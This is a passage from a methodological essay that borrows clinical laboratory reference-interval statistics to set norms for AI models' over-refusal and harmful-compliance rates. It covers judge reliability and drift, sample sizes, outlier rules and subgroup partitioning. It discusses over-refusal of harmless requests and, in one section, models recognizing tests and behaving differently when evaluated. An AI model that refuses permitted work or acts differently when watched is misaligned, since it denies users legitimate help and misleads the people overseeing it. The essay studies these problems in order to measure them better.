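At temperature 1.0, 23.6% of the requests to Llama changed label, or about 207 of the 876. Even if each of those 207 had an equal chance of being refused or not, and the others never changed, the overall refusal rate would have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points. This is small compared with the effects of the system prompt in *RefusalBench*. The variation would be a larger problem for a single category of harm. If a category had 30 requests and seven of them varied in this way, the standard deviation would be 4.4 percentage points.

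For harmful requests, the definition of the measurand should also include the number of attempts. Larsen found that 454 of 3,504 request-model combinations produced full compliance at least once in the 20 settings. A test with one attempt per request would miss many of these, but a determined user can ask again.

All four models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters), and Larsen says larger ones may behave differently. The leading models of 2026 could be more or less stable. The experiment used harmful requests, so it gives no direct estimate for over-refusal.

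### How wrong the judge can be

Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers. That sounds high, but most of the answers were refusals, so two judges would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If each judge had handed out its labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed about 71.2% of the time, so

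κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) ≈ 0.62.

The judges thus achieved 62% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which by convention counts as substantial but isn't enough to make them interchangeable. The Llama judge labeled 940 answers as refusals that Claude labeled as full compliance, and the reverse happened six times. The Llama judge labeled 87.0% of all answers as refusals and 5.6% as full compliance, compared with 80.4% and 8.3% for Claude. An interval built with the Llama judge could therefore easily flag an ordinary model tested with Claude. Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because the difference between the judges is systematic.

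Judges also have random error. When a model gave exactly the same answer to a request five times, Larsen checked whether Claude, the judge, gave it the same label each time. The labels differed for one of 643 such requests to Llama and nine of 154 to Qwen 2.5. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistency. A tester who measures a judge's precision on one model's answers therefore can't assume the same precision on another's.

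Another instrument is a list of phrases. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) detects refusals by searching answers for phrases such as "I cannot", "as an AI" and "I do not have". This method is easy to run and perfectly repeatable, but a helpful answer can contain "I do not have", and a refusal can avoid every phrase on the list. The error may also depend on the settings. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) took harmful requests that a small Qwen model refuses at temperature 0 and repeated them at higher temperatures. Between temperatures 1.0 and 2.0, the share of answers that began with a conventional refusal fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, because the model was still refusing but in other words. A tester who looked only for the usual openings would have reported a fall of 25 points, while by the study's figures the true refusal rate fell only from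 about 96% to about 93%.

Even a good judge needs a rule for what to count. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the judge scores responses from 0 for a complete refusal to 100 for a direct answer, with 50 for a heavily hedged answer. Turning these scores into a rate requires choosing a cut-off. Larsen's three labels require a similar choice about partial answers. Across the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label on average, but this fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

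Finally, the judge may refuse to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one judge declined to rate a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another declined none. Rewording the judge's prompt could also change whether it answered. If testers exclude items without verdicts, they probably exclude the most sensitive requests, which matter most in a safety test.

### Control materials and traceability

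Laboratories catch errors like these with control materials, which are samples with known values. A technician measures them alongside the patients' samples, and if a control reads too high, the instrument has probably shifted. Abdel Ghafar and El-Masry recommend that, before adopting a method, a laboratory measure at least two controls with different concentrations three times a day for five days.

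But someone has to establish the control's true value. Traceability means that a documented chain of comparisons connects a routine result to an accepted standard. Cholesterol has one of the best-developed chains. It starts with a "definitive" method based on mass spectrometry at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leech (2000) explains in *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Cholesterol Standards Program* that this method is far too slow and expensive for ordinary use. The next link is a reference method at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A network of laboratories reproduces the CDC's method, and manufacturers and clinical laboratories compare their results with the network's. The CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Measurements Traceable to the National Reference System for Cholesterol* gives targets of at most 3% for bias and 3% for random error. A laboratory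 that passes receives a certificate that expires after six months.

The CDC also keeps pools of frozen blood serum to check whether its own reference values drift over the years. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Lipid Standardization in the United States* (Hoerger, Wittenborn and Young, 2011) points out that only a few manufacturers make the testing equipment, so calibrating it improves results even in laboratories that never joined the program. Regular checks are still necessary. In *CDC's Progress on CVD Biomarker Standardization* (Danilenko, 2021), a CDC chemist describes how weekly data revealed a small shift in one manufacturer's calibration, which the company corrected before it affected patients.

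The standard doesn't have to be the most accurate method available. *Global Standardization of Lipid/Lipoprotein Testing* (Miida, 2024) reports that the CDC's network adopted an older chemical method that gives results about 2% too high, although mass spectrometry already existed. The major studies of cholesterol and heart disease had used that method, and the CDC wanted new results to remain comparable with theirs. A small, stable error that everyone shares does little harm, because treatment thresholds contain the same error.

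Tempest-Walters cites this program as a precedent for AI and argues that cholesterol could be reliably linked to heart disease only after standardization. But by Miida's account, the Framingham Study reported a link in 1957, when American laboratories' measurements still disagreed badly. A single study can find such a link if its own measurements are consistent. Other laboratories can apply the result only if measurements are standardized, and the same is true of a shared reference interval.

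For over-refusal, the equivalent of a control would be a set of answers with agreed labels, including clear refusals, full answers and some of the partial answers that judges dispute. Every tester would run their judge on this set and report its bias. The chain above it is harder to build, because whether a hedged answer counts as a refusal is partly a matter of definition, while the amount of cholesterol in a sample doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *RefusalBench* notes that telling a justified refusal from an excessive one requires independent experts. The top of the chain would therefore have to be a panel of people following written rules. Medicine has precedents for relying on agreed rules. The measured activity of an enzyme depends on the temperature and chemicals in the test, so laboratories agree on a procedure.

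Controls can also mislead. Manufacturers process control serum to make it last longer, and many instruments then respond to it differently than to fresh blood. Chemists call this a matrix effect. GAO describes a study of 997 laboratories in which about 70% of the 37 methods showed a significant bias on processed serum. On fresh-frozen serum, the average bias across laboratories was only 0.1%. A laboratory could fail its control and still measure patients correctly, and presumably it could also pass and measure them incorrectly. A control set full of old models' answers could mislead in the same way. A judge that labels those answers perfectly may still mislabel a new model's longer or subtler refusals, just as Claude labeled Llama's answers more consistently than Qwen's.

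### Has the model changed, or the judge?

Many testers use a judge that its developer hosts and can update without warning. If a score then falls, the tester can't tell whether the model got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a solution that works much like a control material. Before monitoring begins, the tester sets aside 200 answers with human ratings. For every five new answers, the current judge also re-scores one from this set. The answers in the set don't change, so if their scores move away from the human ratings, the judge must have changed.

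It is hard to decide when a score has moved enough to suggest that the judge has changed. If someone repeats a 5% test after every observation, false alarms accumulate, as they do when a patient has many blood tests. Li instead treats the evidence as a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. Each bettor starts with a capital of 1. If the judge is unchanged, that capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100, the level that triggers an alarm, is at most 1%. Each of the five quality scores has one bettor for upward drift and one for downward drift, so the chance of any false alarm across the ten bettors is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

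Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries, in simulated streams of 1,200 items with 60 runs for each condition. When nothing had changed, the method raised a false alarm about the judge in two of 60 runs on each dataset. A conventional test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms in 75% of runs on chatbot answers and 67% of runs on summaries. Li calls this repeated test the industry standard but offers no survey to support that.

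The method also has to detect real changes. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another that scored slightly more generously, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, missing it in the other ten. Li also told the same judge to be stricter, which was a better test because it made the product look worse. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and made no mistakes on summaries. This required waiting up to 300 items after an alarm about the product, in case an alarm about the judge followed, and having enough frozen answers. With only 50 of these, re-scored a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers.

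Li measured general quality, not safety, but the design should work for refusals without much difficulty. It costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every item. The main reservation is the matrix effect, because a frozen set shows only that the judge still scores old answers as it did before. A tester would need to add newly labeled answers from time to time to learn whether it scores new ones equally well.

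### Models that recognize a test

Language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and they may behave differently when they do. If a model refused fewer harmless requests under test than in real conversations, its measured over-refusal rate would be too low, even if every row of the measurand were fixed and the judge made no mistakes.

A technician who knows that a sample is a control might measure it with special care, so the CDC sends laboratories blinded samples, three a week for 12 weeks (Pan American Health Organization [PAHO], 2019). Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may itself detect a test and behave differently, so blinding would mean making test requests indistinguishable from those of real users.

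Patients are a closer comparison. Someone expecting a cholesterol test may eat better for a few days beforehand. GAO notes the recommendation that patients keep to their usual diet for at least two weeks before the test, but this depends on their cooperation. For diabetes, doctors have a better option, a blood test for glycated hemoglobin. It reflects average blood sugar over two or three months, so a few days of dieting barely affects it. The nearest equivalent for a model would be its refusals over months of real conversations. Hosts hold those records, but privacy limits what they can share. The records would also be a different measurand from responses to a fixed list of requests, so they would need their own interval.

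## How the limits are calculated and how many models they need

Calculating the limits takes little time once a tester has chosen the reference models and the measurand, but finding enough models for the calculation is harder.

### Sorting and counting

Laboratories usually use a nonparametric method, which doesn't require the results to follow a particular distribution. They sort the *n* results from lowest to highest. The lower limit is the result with rank 0.025(*n* + 1), and the upper limit is the one with rank 0.975(*n* + 1). If a rank isn't a whole number, they interpolate between the two neighboring results.

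CLSI (2010) calculates a reference interval for ALT, a liver enzyme, using results from 120 women studying medicine at the University of Virginia. The limits are the results ranked 0.025 × 121 ≈ 3 and 0.975 × 121 ≈ 118, counting from the lowest. These were 6 and 46 U/L, so the reference interval is 6 to 46 U/L. The exact values of the two highest results, 47 and 65, don't affect the upper limit, which would still be 46 if the 65 had been 650.

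This method needs at least 39 results. On average, *n* random results divide a population into *n* + 1 equal parts, so the lowest of 39 results has 1/40 of the population, or 2.5%, below it. The lowest result is the lower limit, and the highest is the upper limit. In a smaller sample, the lowest and highest results are, on average, not extreme enough to mark these limits. The 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), whose over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, are too few for this method.

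A limit that depends on one extreme result is very uncertain, and 39 results can't even show how uncertain. Laboratories usually express the uncertainty as a 90% confidence interval around each limit, which allows a 5% chance of error at each end. The nonparametric version runs between two of the sorted results, and its outer end can't lie beyond the most extreme one. So the chance that all *n* results fall on the inner side of the true limit has to be 5% or less:

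0.975^*n* ≤ 0.05.

With 39 results, this chance is 37%. It first drops below 5% at 119 results, which is why 120 are usually requested. The same calculation gives 146 results for a 95% confidence interval and 210 for a 99% one, and CLSI lists both figures.

With 120 results, the confidence interval for the upper limit runs from the 114th result to the 120th. For the women's ALT, that is from 36 to 65, so the true limit could be well below or well above 46. CLSI cites a suggestion that this confidence interval should be less than a fifth as wide as the reference interval, but here it is almost three quarters as wide because of the long tail of high values. For very skewed results, CLSI cites a proposal to test up to 700 people.

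Safety rates are often skewed in the same way. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of harmless instructions, but the highest rate was 57.0%. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe requests. Both studies tested more than 39 models but fewer than 120, before any unsound models are excluded.

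### Smaller samples

A laboratory can manage with fewer people if it is willing to assume a shape. If the results follow a bell curve with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, the limits are *x̄* ± 1.96*s*, and the 90% confidence interval around each limit is approximately

limit ± 2.81 × *s* / √*n*.

This parametric method uses every result, not only those near the ends, so as few as 55 people may be enough, according to *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision*. But a bell curve extends below zero, and enzyme levels and refusal rates can't be negative, so laboratories often take logarithms of the results, calculate the limits, and convert them back. Some models refuse nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so a tester would have to add a small constant to each rate first or choose another transformation.

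The robust method reduces the influence of extreme results. In MedCalc's *Reference Interval*, the calculation starts with the median, *T*₁, and a measure of spread, *T*₂, which is the results' median distance from *T*₁, divided by 0.6745. Each result gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from *T*₁ and reaches zero at 3*T*₂. The computer recalculates *T*₁ and *T*₂ with these weights and repeats the process until they stop changing. The limits are then *T*₁ ± 1.96*T*₂.

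MedCalc accepts as few as 40 results for the robust method. CLSI is reluctant to go below 80, and its data support that caution. With calcium results from 40 men, the reference interval was 9.1 to 10.5 mg/dL, and the confidence interval for the lower limit alone was 9.0 to 10.1. Even with ALT results from 80 women, the robust method gave an upper limit of 39, compared with 46 from the nonparametric method with all 120 women. Some of that difference may be chance, but a method that gives little weight to the long tail tends to set a low upper limit.

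Another option is bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the original one, allowing repeats, and calculates the limits for each. The spread of these limits indicates their uncertainty. The electrophysiology guide describes this method as suitable for samples of around 40. However, no resample can contain a value higher than the highest in the original, so bootstrapping can't make up for a tail that the sample missed. For fewer than 20 results, the guide recommends listing them in order without calculating limits.

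### When to delete an outlier

Laboratories check for outliers before they calculate the limits. Dixon's rule compares *D*, the gap between the most extreme result and its neighbor, with *R*, the range of all the results. If *D*/*R* is at least one third, the laboratory deletes the extreme result. For the women's ALT, *D*/*R* is (65 − 47)/60 = 0.30, so the laboratory keeps the 65. It would also keep the model that refused 57.0% of harmless instructions in the robot-control benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%, so *D* is at most 10.7 points, and *R* is at least 47, which makes *D*/*R* less than one third.

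Dixon's rule can miss outliers that come in groups, because each one has a close neighbor. Tukey's rule avoids this by using only the middle half of the results to set its cutoffs. If *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles, it deletes any result below *Q*₁ − 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) or above *Q*₃ + 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁).

Tukey's rule can badly distort the reference limits when the data are skewed. The quartiles for the women's ALT are 12 and 21, so the rule's upper boundary is 34.5. Seven of the 120 women have results above it, and deleting them would lower the upper reference limit from 46 to 29. If the laboratory takes logarithms first, as CLSI advises for skewed results, the rule deletes only the lowest result and the highest.

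CLSI generally advises keeping outliers unless there is a known error. It adds that deleting one extreme value doesn't change limits based on at least 120 results, but in its own example, deleting the 65 changes the upper limit to 39, the 117th of the remaining 119 results.

An outlier in a group of supposedly sound models may be an unsound model that the screening missed, in which case the screening may also have missed others with less extreme scores. It may also be a sound model that behaves unusually. Deleting a sound model would make the interval too narrow, and testers would flag the next model like it. Testers can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

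The test conditions may also be the cause. In the robot-control benchmark, a small medical model called MedGemma 4B refused 7.0% of harmless instructions, but 96.3% when the researchers added reminders to be a responsible AI. A tester who finds such a high rate should check the system prompt before deleting the result. Among the 26 proprietary models in the same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo violated medical ethics in response to 93.3% of harmful instructions, compared with a median of 23.7%. A tester could reasonably exclude it as too old, but should set the age rule before seeing the scores and apply it to every old model.

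### A worked example

Neither *SORRY-Bench* nor the robot-control benchmark screened its models for soundness, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 79 models pass the screening, and a tester measures each one's over-refusal rate on the same requests. Many are fine-tuned copies of others in the group. The last column shows what remains when the tester keeps only the original model from each family.

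| Over-refusal rate | All models | Near-duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3 |
| 2% | 9 | 7 |
| 3% | 15 | 11 |
| 4% | 16 | 12 |
| 5% | 12 | 9 |
| 6% | 8 | 7 |
| 7% | 5 | 4 |
| 8% | 3 | 3 |
| 9% | 2 | 2 |
| 12% | 1 | 0 |
| 13% | 2 | 0 |
| 14% | 2 | 1 |
| 15% | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 79 | 59 |

With all 79 models, the ranks are 0.025 × 80 = 2 and 0.975 × 80 = 78. The second-lowest rate is 1% and the second-highest is 14%, so the interval is 1% to 14%. But the six models above 9% are one cautious model and five copies of it.

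After the tester removes the near-duplicates, the ranks are 1.5 and 58.5. The lower limit is still 1%. The upper limit is 11.5%, halfway between the two highest rates, 9% and 14%. A new model that refuses 13% of harmless requests would be inside the first interval and outside the second.

The tester then checks for outliers. The remaining cautious model is 5 points above its neighbor, and the range is 13 points. The ratio is 0.38, so the tester would delete the model under Dixon's rule, and the upper limit would fall to 9%. In the full group, the same rule would have deleted nothing, because the highest rate was only 1 point above the next. CLSI's remedy for such clusters is to test the least extreme member as if it were the only outlier. Here that gives (12 − 9)/(12 − 1) = 0.27, so all six models still stay. Dixon's rule therefore excludes a model for behavior that would be kept if five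 related models shared it. The tester should keep the single model, since it passed the screening and nobody has found an error.

The other methods can serve as a check on the nonparametric limits. Taking logarithms of the 59 rates and applying the parametric formula gives similar limits of 1.4% and 11.6%. Without logarithms, the parametric method gives an upper limit of 9.2% and a lower limit slightly below zero. The robust method starts from the median of 4%, and its first step gives no weight to the three models with the highest rates.

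The logarithmic method gives a 90% confidence interval of 9.5% to 14.2% for the 11.5% limit, if its assumption about the shape of the distribution is right. The nonparametric method can't provide a 90% confidence interval from a sample of 59, because there is a 22% chance that the true limit is higher than every rate in the sample. The logarithmic method's confidence interval is nearly half as wide as the reference interval. By the same formula, narrowing it to a fifth of the reference interval's width would take about 300 unrelated models, and that many probably don't exist.

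Removing near-duplicates also loses information, because they don't behave identically. When the robot-control researchers compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from, seven complied with fewer harmful instructions than their originals. Eye specialists have a similar problem because a patient's two eyes usually give similar but not identical results. The electrophysiology guide recommends using both eyes, and counting a single result twice when a patient has had only one eye tested, so that each patient has equal weight. Its uncertainty estimates come from resampling patients instead of eyes. A tester could likewise keep every model, give each family equal weight, and resample families.

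### Failures that hardly ever happen

For many safety measures, most good models score close to zero. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, counted outright refusals among 3,600 answers from each of four models. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06% and o4-mini 0.03%, while Gemini 3 Flash never refused. The last three models differ by at most two refusals.

In such cases a lower limit is often useless, because nobody would investigate a model for giving too few unsafe answers. The tester needs only an upper limit. CLSI suggests the 97.5th percentile for this, while the electrophysiology guide recommends the 95th. The 95th is easier to estimate, because 59 models are enough for a 90% confidence interval (the condition becomes 0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05). However, 5% of sound models will exceed this limit, instead of 2.5%. A lower limit can still be useful for over-refusal, where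 a rate near zero can be a warning sign.

The number of prompts matters as well as the number of models. The bound of about 3/*n* for *n* conversations without an incident also applies to *n* independent prompts without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 0.1% of the time, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure. If the model fails on one prompt, the tester needs about 4,700 in total.

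Sending the same prompt again doesn't add an independent observation. For several combinations of model and system prompt, *RefusalBench* found no refusals in 180 answers and gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.1%. The upper limit is a little above 3/180, or 1.7%, because the interval is two-sided. But the 180 answers came from 36 requests, each sent five times. If a model always treats the same request in the same way, the sample size is effectively 36 and the bound is about 8%. The bound also applies only to the system prompt the tester used.

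With too few prompts, a reference interval for a rare failure mostly reflects chance. If every reference model has a true failure rate of exactly 0.05% and receives 1,000 prompts, about 61% of the models will show no failures, 30% will show one and 8% will show two. The upper limit, set at the 97.5th percentile, is then two failures, or 0.2%, which is four times the true rate. With 10,000 prompts per model, the limit would be 0.1%. A tester therefore has to use the same number of prompts when applying the limit to a new model.

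### Twenty tests at once

A healthy subject who takes ten independent tests has about a 40% chance of falling outside at least one 95% interval. With 20 tests, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the 12 hazard categories in AILuminate were independent and each had its own 95% interval, the chance for a normal model would be 46%.

The standard correction is to widen every interval. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 20 tests, each interval has to contain about 99.74% of sound models, which leaves 0.13% beyond each limit. Estimating such an interval takes at least 780 models, by the same reasoning that gave 39 for a 95% interval, and many more for a usable confidence interval. This is not feasible for models unless the tester assumes a shape for the extreme tails, where there are hardly any data to check that assumption.

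Counting the abnormal results is more practical. With 20 independent tests, a sound model has an 8% chance of three or more results outside their intervals and a 1.6% chance of four or more. Related tests tend to give abnormal results together, so these chances would be higher, and a tester would have to estimate them from the reference models.

Doctors also consider whether the abnormal results fit together. According to the electrophysiology guide, a slightly small wave in the retina's response to light is more worrying if it is also late, and less worrying if the related measurements are all normal. Similarly, a borderline rate of harmful compliance with questions about weapons would matter more if the rate for explosives were also high. The guide also recommends running only the tests that the patient needs.

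### Estimating the interval from routine results

Indirect methods use results the laboratory already has to estimate the healthy part of the distribution, without identifying which people are healthy. Jones, Haeckel and colleagues describe the main techniques in *Indirect methods for reference interval determination* (2018), written on behalf of an international committee that encourages laboratories to use them.

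In the Hoffmann method, published in 1963, the laboratory plots the cumulative percentage of results on a scale that turns a bell curve into a straight line. If most patients are healthy, the middle of the plot should be nearly straight, while results from sick patients bend the ends. The laboratory extends the straight part to 2.5% and 97.5% and reads off the limits. The method works poorly when the sick group is large.

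The Bhattacharya method works better for overlapping groups. The laboratory sorts the results into bins of equal width, divides each bin's count by the previous bin's count, and takes the logarithm. For a bell curve, these logarithms fall on a descending straight line that crosses zero at the mean, and the slope of the line gives the standard deviation. A person has to choose the bins and decide which four to six form the line, so two people can get different answers from the same data.

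Newer methods automate these choices. The algorithm in *refineR* searches for the distribution of healthy results that best explains the observed data. It assumes that most results are healthy, that the healthy ones follow a bell curve after a suitable transformation, and that some part of the range contains almost no results from sick patients. Laboratories are using it on current data, as in *Indirect estimation of serum enzymes reference intervals in adults* (February 2026).

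Indirect methods need far more data than a direct study. Jones and colleagues call 1,000 subjects a small number and 10,000 a large one, and no collection of separately trained models is close to either size. But a large host may run thousands of deployments for its customers, and a refusal rate could be calculated for each from its logs. Like hospital records, these logs come from real use, so they would also avoid the problem of models recognizing a test.

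The first assumption is that most deployments are sound. This is plausible for ordinary customer-service chatbots, but the host would be assuming it without evidence. The assumption would fail if the host used only conversations that a safety filter had flagged. Similarly, ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, warns against using indirect methods for confirmatory tests because doctors order those tests mainly for people they already suspect are ill.

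Even if most deployments were sound, the methods might identify the wrong group. They identify the largest cluster of similar results, which in a hospital is probably the healthy patients but in a host's logs could be the deployments that run on the most popular model. Results also depend on the users. A chatbot for chemists will receive more alarming requests than one for recipes and may refuse more of them, although both are working properly. The host would have to compare deployments on similar requests, and somebody would have to decide which of those requests were harmless.

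Doctors retest sick patients more often than healthy ones, so Jones and colleagues recommend keeping one result per patient, preferably the last from each illness, when the patient is most likely to have recovered. Users also tend to try again after a refusal, so a host should count each series of attempts once. The first attempt gives a fairer estimate of over-refusal than the last, because by then the user may have found a wording that the model accepts.

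Harmful compliance is a worse candidate because its rates pile up near zero in good deployments, so there may be no bell curve to find, even after a transformation. Jones and colleagues urge caution with very skewed measurements, such as troponin, and point out that disease can itself cause the skew. Liver enzyme results look close to a bell curve in lean people, but including overweight people, many of whom have fatty livers, adds a long tail of high results. A transformation that makes the whole group fit a bell curve would then count fatty livers as healthy. A host that did the same with harmful compliance rates could set an upper limit that includes its unsafe deployments.

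## When groups of models need separate intervals

Doctors check the kidneys by measuring creatinine in the blood. Men usually have more of it than women, because muscle produces creatinine and men tend to have more muscle. If a laboratory used one interval for everybody, it would flag too many healthy men and could miss a woman whose kidneys were starting to fail. Laboratories therefore use separate creatinine intervals for men and women. The obvious ways to group language models are by size and by developer, but each group would need its own 120 reference models, so testers should have a good reason to split them.

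### How laboratories decide whether to split

An ordinary significance test can't settle whether two groups need separate intervals, because with enough people even a trivial difference becomes significant. Harris and Boyd (1990), in *On dividing reference data into subgroups to produce separate reference ranges*, showed that splitting the groups may barely reduce the variation between people even when the difference between the groups' averages is highly significant. They also found that splitting may be necessary when the difference has a clear physiological cause, because a common interval can then leave the wrong share of each group outside its limits.

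Their test starts with the usual statistic for comparing two averages:

*z* = |*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂| / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *x̄* is a group's average, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of people in it. The laboratory then compares *z* with a critical value that also depends on the sample size:

*z*\* = 3 × √(*n̄* / 120)

where *n̄* is the average number of people per group. Making both groups four times larger doubles *z* for the same difference, but it also doubles *z*\*, so the sample size cancels out. For two groups of equal size and spread, the test recommends splitting when the averages differ by more than 3 × √(2/120) = 0.387 standard deviations.

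Sources differ on the constant. *An appraisal of statistical procedures used in derivation of reference intervals* (Ichihara and Boyd, 2010) confirms that the original factor was 3 and gives the same threshold of 0.387 standard deviations, but it also mentions an adjustment to 5, which would raise the threshold to 0.645. Boyd helped design the original test, so the paper is presumably right that the factor was first 3, though this doesn't show which factor works better.

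Two groups can also have the same average but different limits if one group varies more. So another common rule is to split them when one group's standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the other's. *Genotype-specific reference interval of haptoglobin tests in a Chinese population* applies both rules to haptoglobin, a blood protein that binds hemoglobin from broken red cells.

These rules only indirectly measure what matters to patients, which is the share of healthy people in each group who fall outside the common limits. That share should be 2.5% at each end. Lahti's test uses these shares directly. Under this test, a laboratory should split the groups if more than 4.1% or less than 0.9% of any group lies beyond a limit, and use a common interval if every share is between 1.8% and 3.2%. In all other cases, the laboratory uses its own judgment. If two equally large, bell-shaped groups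 have the same spread and their averages are 0.645 standard deviations apart, the shares are almost exactly 4.1% and 0.9%. Lahti's test and the stricter version of Harris and Boyd's test therefore agree in this simple case.

*Are the common reference intervals truly common?* (2004) compared the two methods on blood tests from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and found that neither was ideal for more than two groups. This is a drawback when comparing a dozen developers.

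Ichihara's standard deviation ratio can handle several groups at once. An analysis of variance separates the variation between groups from the variation between individuals, and the ratio is

SD between groups / SD between individuals.

The laboratory splits the groups if this ratio is 0.4 or more. Baz, Ichihara and colleagues (2021) applied this rule to 691 Egyptian volunteers in *Establishment of reference intervals of clinical chemistry analytes for the adult population*. The ratio for sex was 0.97 for creatinine and 0.64 for uric acid, but only 0.27 for HDL cholesterol, which laboratories often split by sex anyway.

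Because the ratio mostly reflects differences in the middle of the distribution, Baz and colleagues also compared the limits themselves. They divided the difference between the men's and women's upper limits by about a quarter (1/3.92) of the common interval's width, and did the same for the lower limits. If either result exceeded 0.375, they considered splitting the interval. Thirteen tests, including HDL cholesterol, got separate intervals for men and women on this second criterion alone. Six others met the criteria for splitting, but Baz and colleagues kept a common interval because the actual differences at the limits were too small to matter.

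### One hormone, several verdicts

Cho, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Reference intervals for intact FGF 23 in healthy Korean adults*, measured a hormone that controls phosphate in 193 men and 193 women. After a transformation that made the results bell-shaped, the men averaged 9.17 with a standard deviation of 1.21, and the women averaged 8.52 with a standard deviation of 1.26. So

*z* = 0.65 / √(1.21²/193 + 1.26²/193) = 5.17.

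In calculating the critical value, Cho and colleagues divided the total number of people by 120, not the average number per group. They got a critical value of 5.38 and kept one interval for both sexes. Only the average group size produces the threshold of 0.387. With that size, the critical value is 3.80 and the test supports separate intervals. The table also shows results from the other tests, calculated from the same means and standard deviations.

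| Test | Result | Threshold | Split by sex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Boyd, factor 3, average group size | 5.17 | 3.80 | Yes |
| The same, with the total number of people | 5.17 | 5.38 | No |
| Harris and Boyd, factor 5, average group size | 5.17 | 6.34 | No |
| Larger standard deviation / smaller | 1.04 | 1.5 | No |
| Lahti, largest share beyond a common limit | 4.1% | 4.1% | On the line |
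| Ichihara's standard deviation ratio | 0.37 | 0.40 | No |

The men and women differ by about half a standard deviation, and at that difference the tests give conflicting results on whether the groups need separate intervals. No threshold is more authoritative than the others, so testers should choose one before they see the data.

Age was a clearer reason to use separate intervals. People in their twenties had much lower levels than older people, among both men and women. Cho and colleagues gave them an interval of 26 to 79 pg/mL, compared with 32 to 107 for everyone aged 30 or over. The common interval was 28 to 100, so a 25-year-old with a level of 90 would have counted as normal.

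### Curves instead of steps

Splitting at 30 means that a person with a level of 90 is abnormal at 29 and normal a year later, even though the body doesn't change suddenly at 30. The study included only 12 people in their thirties, so it can't show precisely when the level rises.

The alternative is to let the limits change continuously with age, as on a child's growth chart. The usual method for growth charts, called LMS, estimates three smooth curves: the median *M*, the relative spread *S*, and a power *L* that corrects for skewness. At age *t*, the limits are

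*M*(*t*) × (1 + *L*(*t*) × *S*(*t*) × *z*)^(1/*L*(*t*)),

with *z* = −1.96 for the lower limit and +1.96 for the upper one. Each person's result contributes to the curves at nearby ages as well, so the laboratory doesn't need 120 people for every birthday.

A tester could do the same for model size, with the logarithm of the parameter count in place of age. In an invented example, the median over-refusal rate is 4% for models with 8 billion parameters and 2% for models with 70 billion, and *S* is 0.5 and *L* is 0.3 at both sizes. The interval is then about 1.3% to 9.4% for the smaller models and 0.6% to 4.7% for the larger ones, so a rate of 6% would be ordinary for a small model but high for a large one.

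However, age is easier to measure than size. Many developers don't publish their models' parameter counts, and those that do may give two for the same model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, one of the models in *RefusalBench*, has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time, so it could go at two very different places on the curve. A curve is also useful only if behavior changes fairly consistently with size, and the evidence for that is mixed.

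### Duffy-null: a harmless cause behind a population label

Neutrophils are white blood cells that fight bacteria and fungi. A low count, often defined as fewer than 1.5 billion per liter, can be a sign of leukemia or failing bone marrow.

Some healthy people have low neutrophil counts because of a gene variant. People with two copies of it are called Duffy-null because their red blood cells lack a protein named the Duffy antigen. *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the malaria parasites, uses this protein to enter red cells, so the variant protects against it. This protection probably explains why the variant is very common in sub-Saharan Africa and fairly common in parts of the Arabian Peninsula. Duffy-null people have fewer neutrophils circulating in the blood, but their bone marrow works normally and they don't get more infections than other people.

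Most laboratories based their neutrophil intervals on people of mainly European descent, few of whom are Duffy-null. Under these intervals, many healthy people elsewhere are labeled abnormal, including 50.9% of those in one Saudi sample. A doctor who sees a low count may repeat the test, refer the patient to a specialist and eventually order a bone marrow biopsy, which involves pushing a needle into the hip bone. In a healthy Duffy-null patient, the biopsy finds nothing wrong. Doctors may also reduce a cancer patient's chemotherapy or withhold a drug because of a count that is normal for that person.

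Neutrophil intervals should be partitioned by Duffy status rather than race. For years, doctors called the low counts in Duffy-null people "benign ethnic neutropenia", which suggests giving Black patients their own interval. That would spare many of them unnecessary tests, but only about two thirds of Black Americans are Duffy-null. The lower limit would be too low for the other third, and a doctor could miss a real shortage of neutrophils. A Duffy-null patient from Saudi Arabia might get the interval for white patients and have an unnecessary biopsy. Using Duffy status, which a blood test can determine, avoids both errors.

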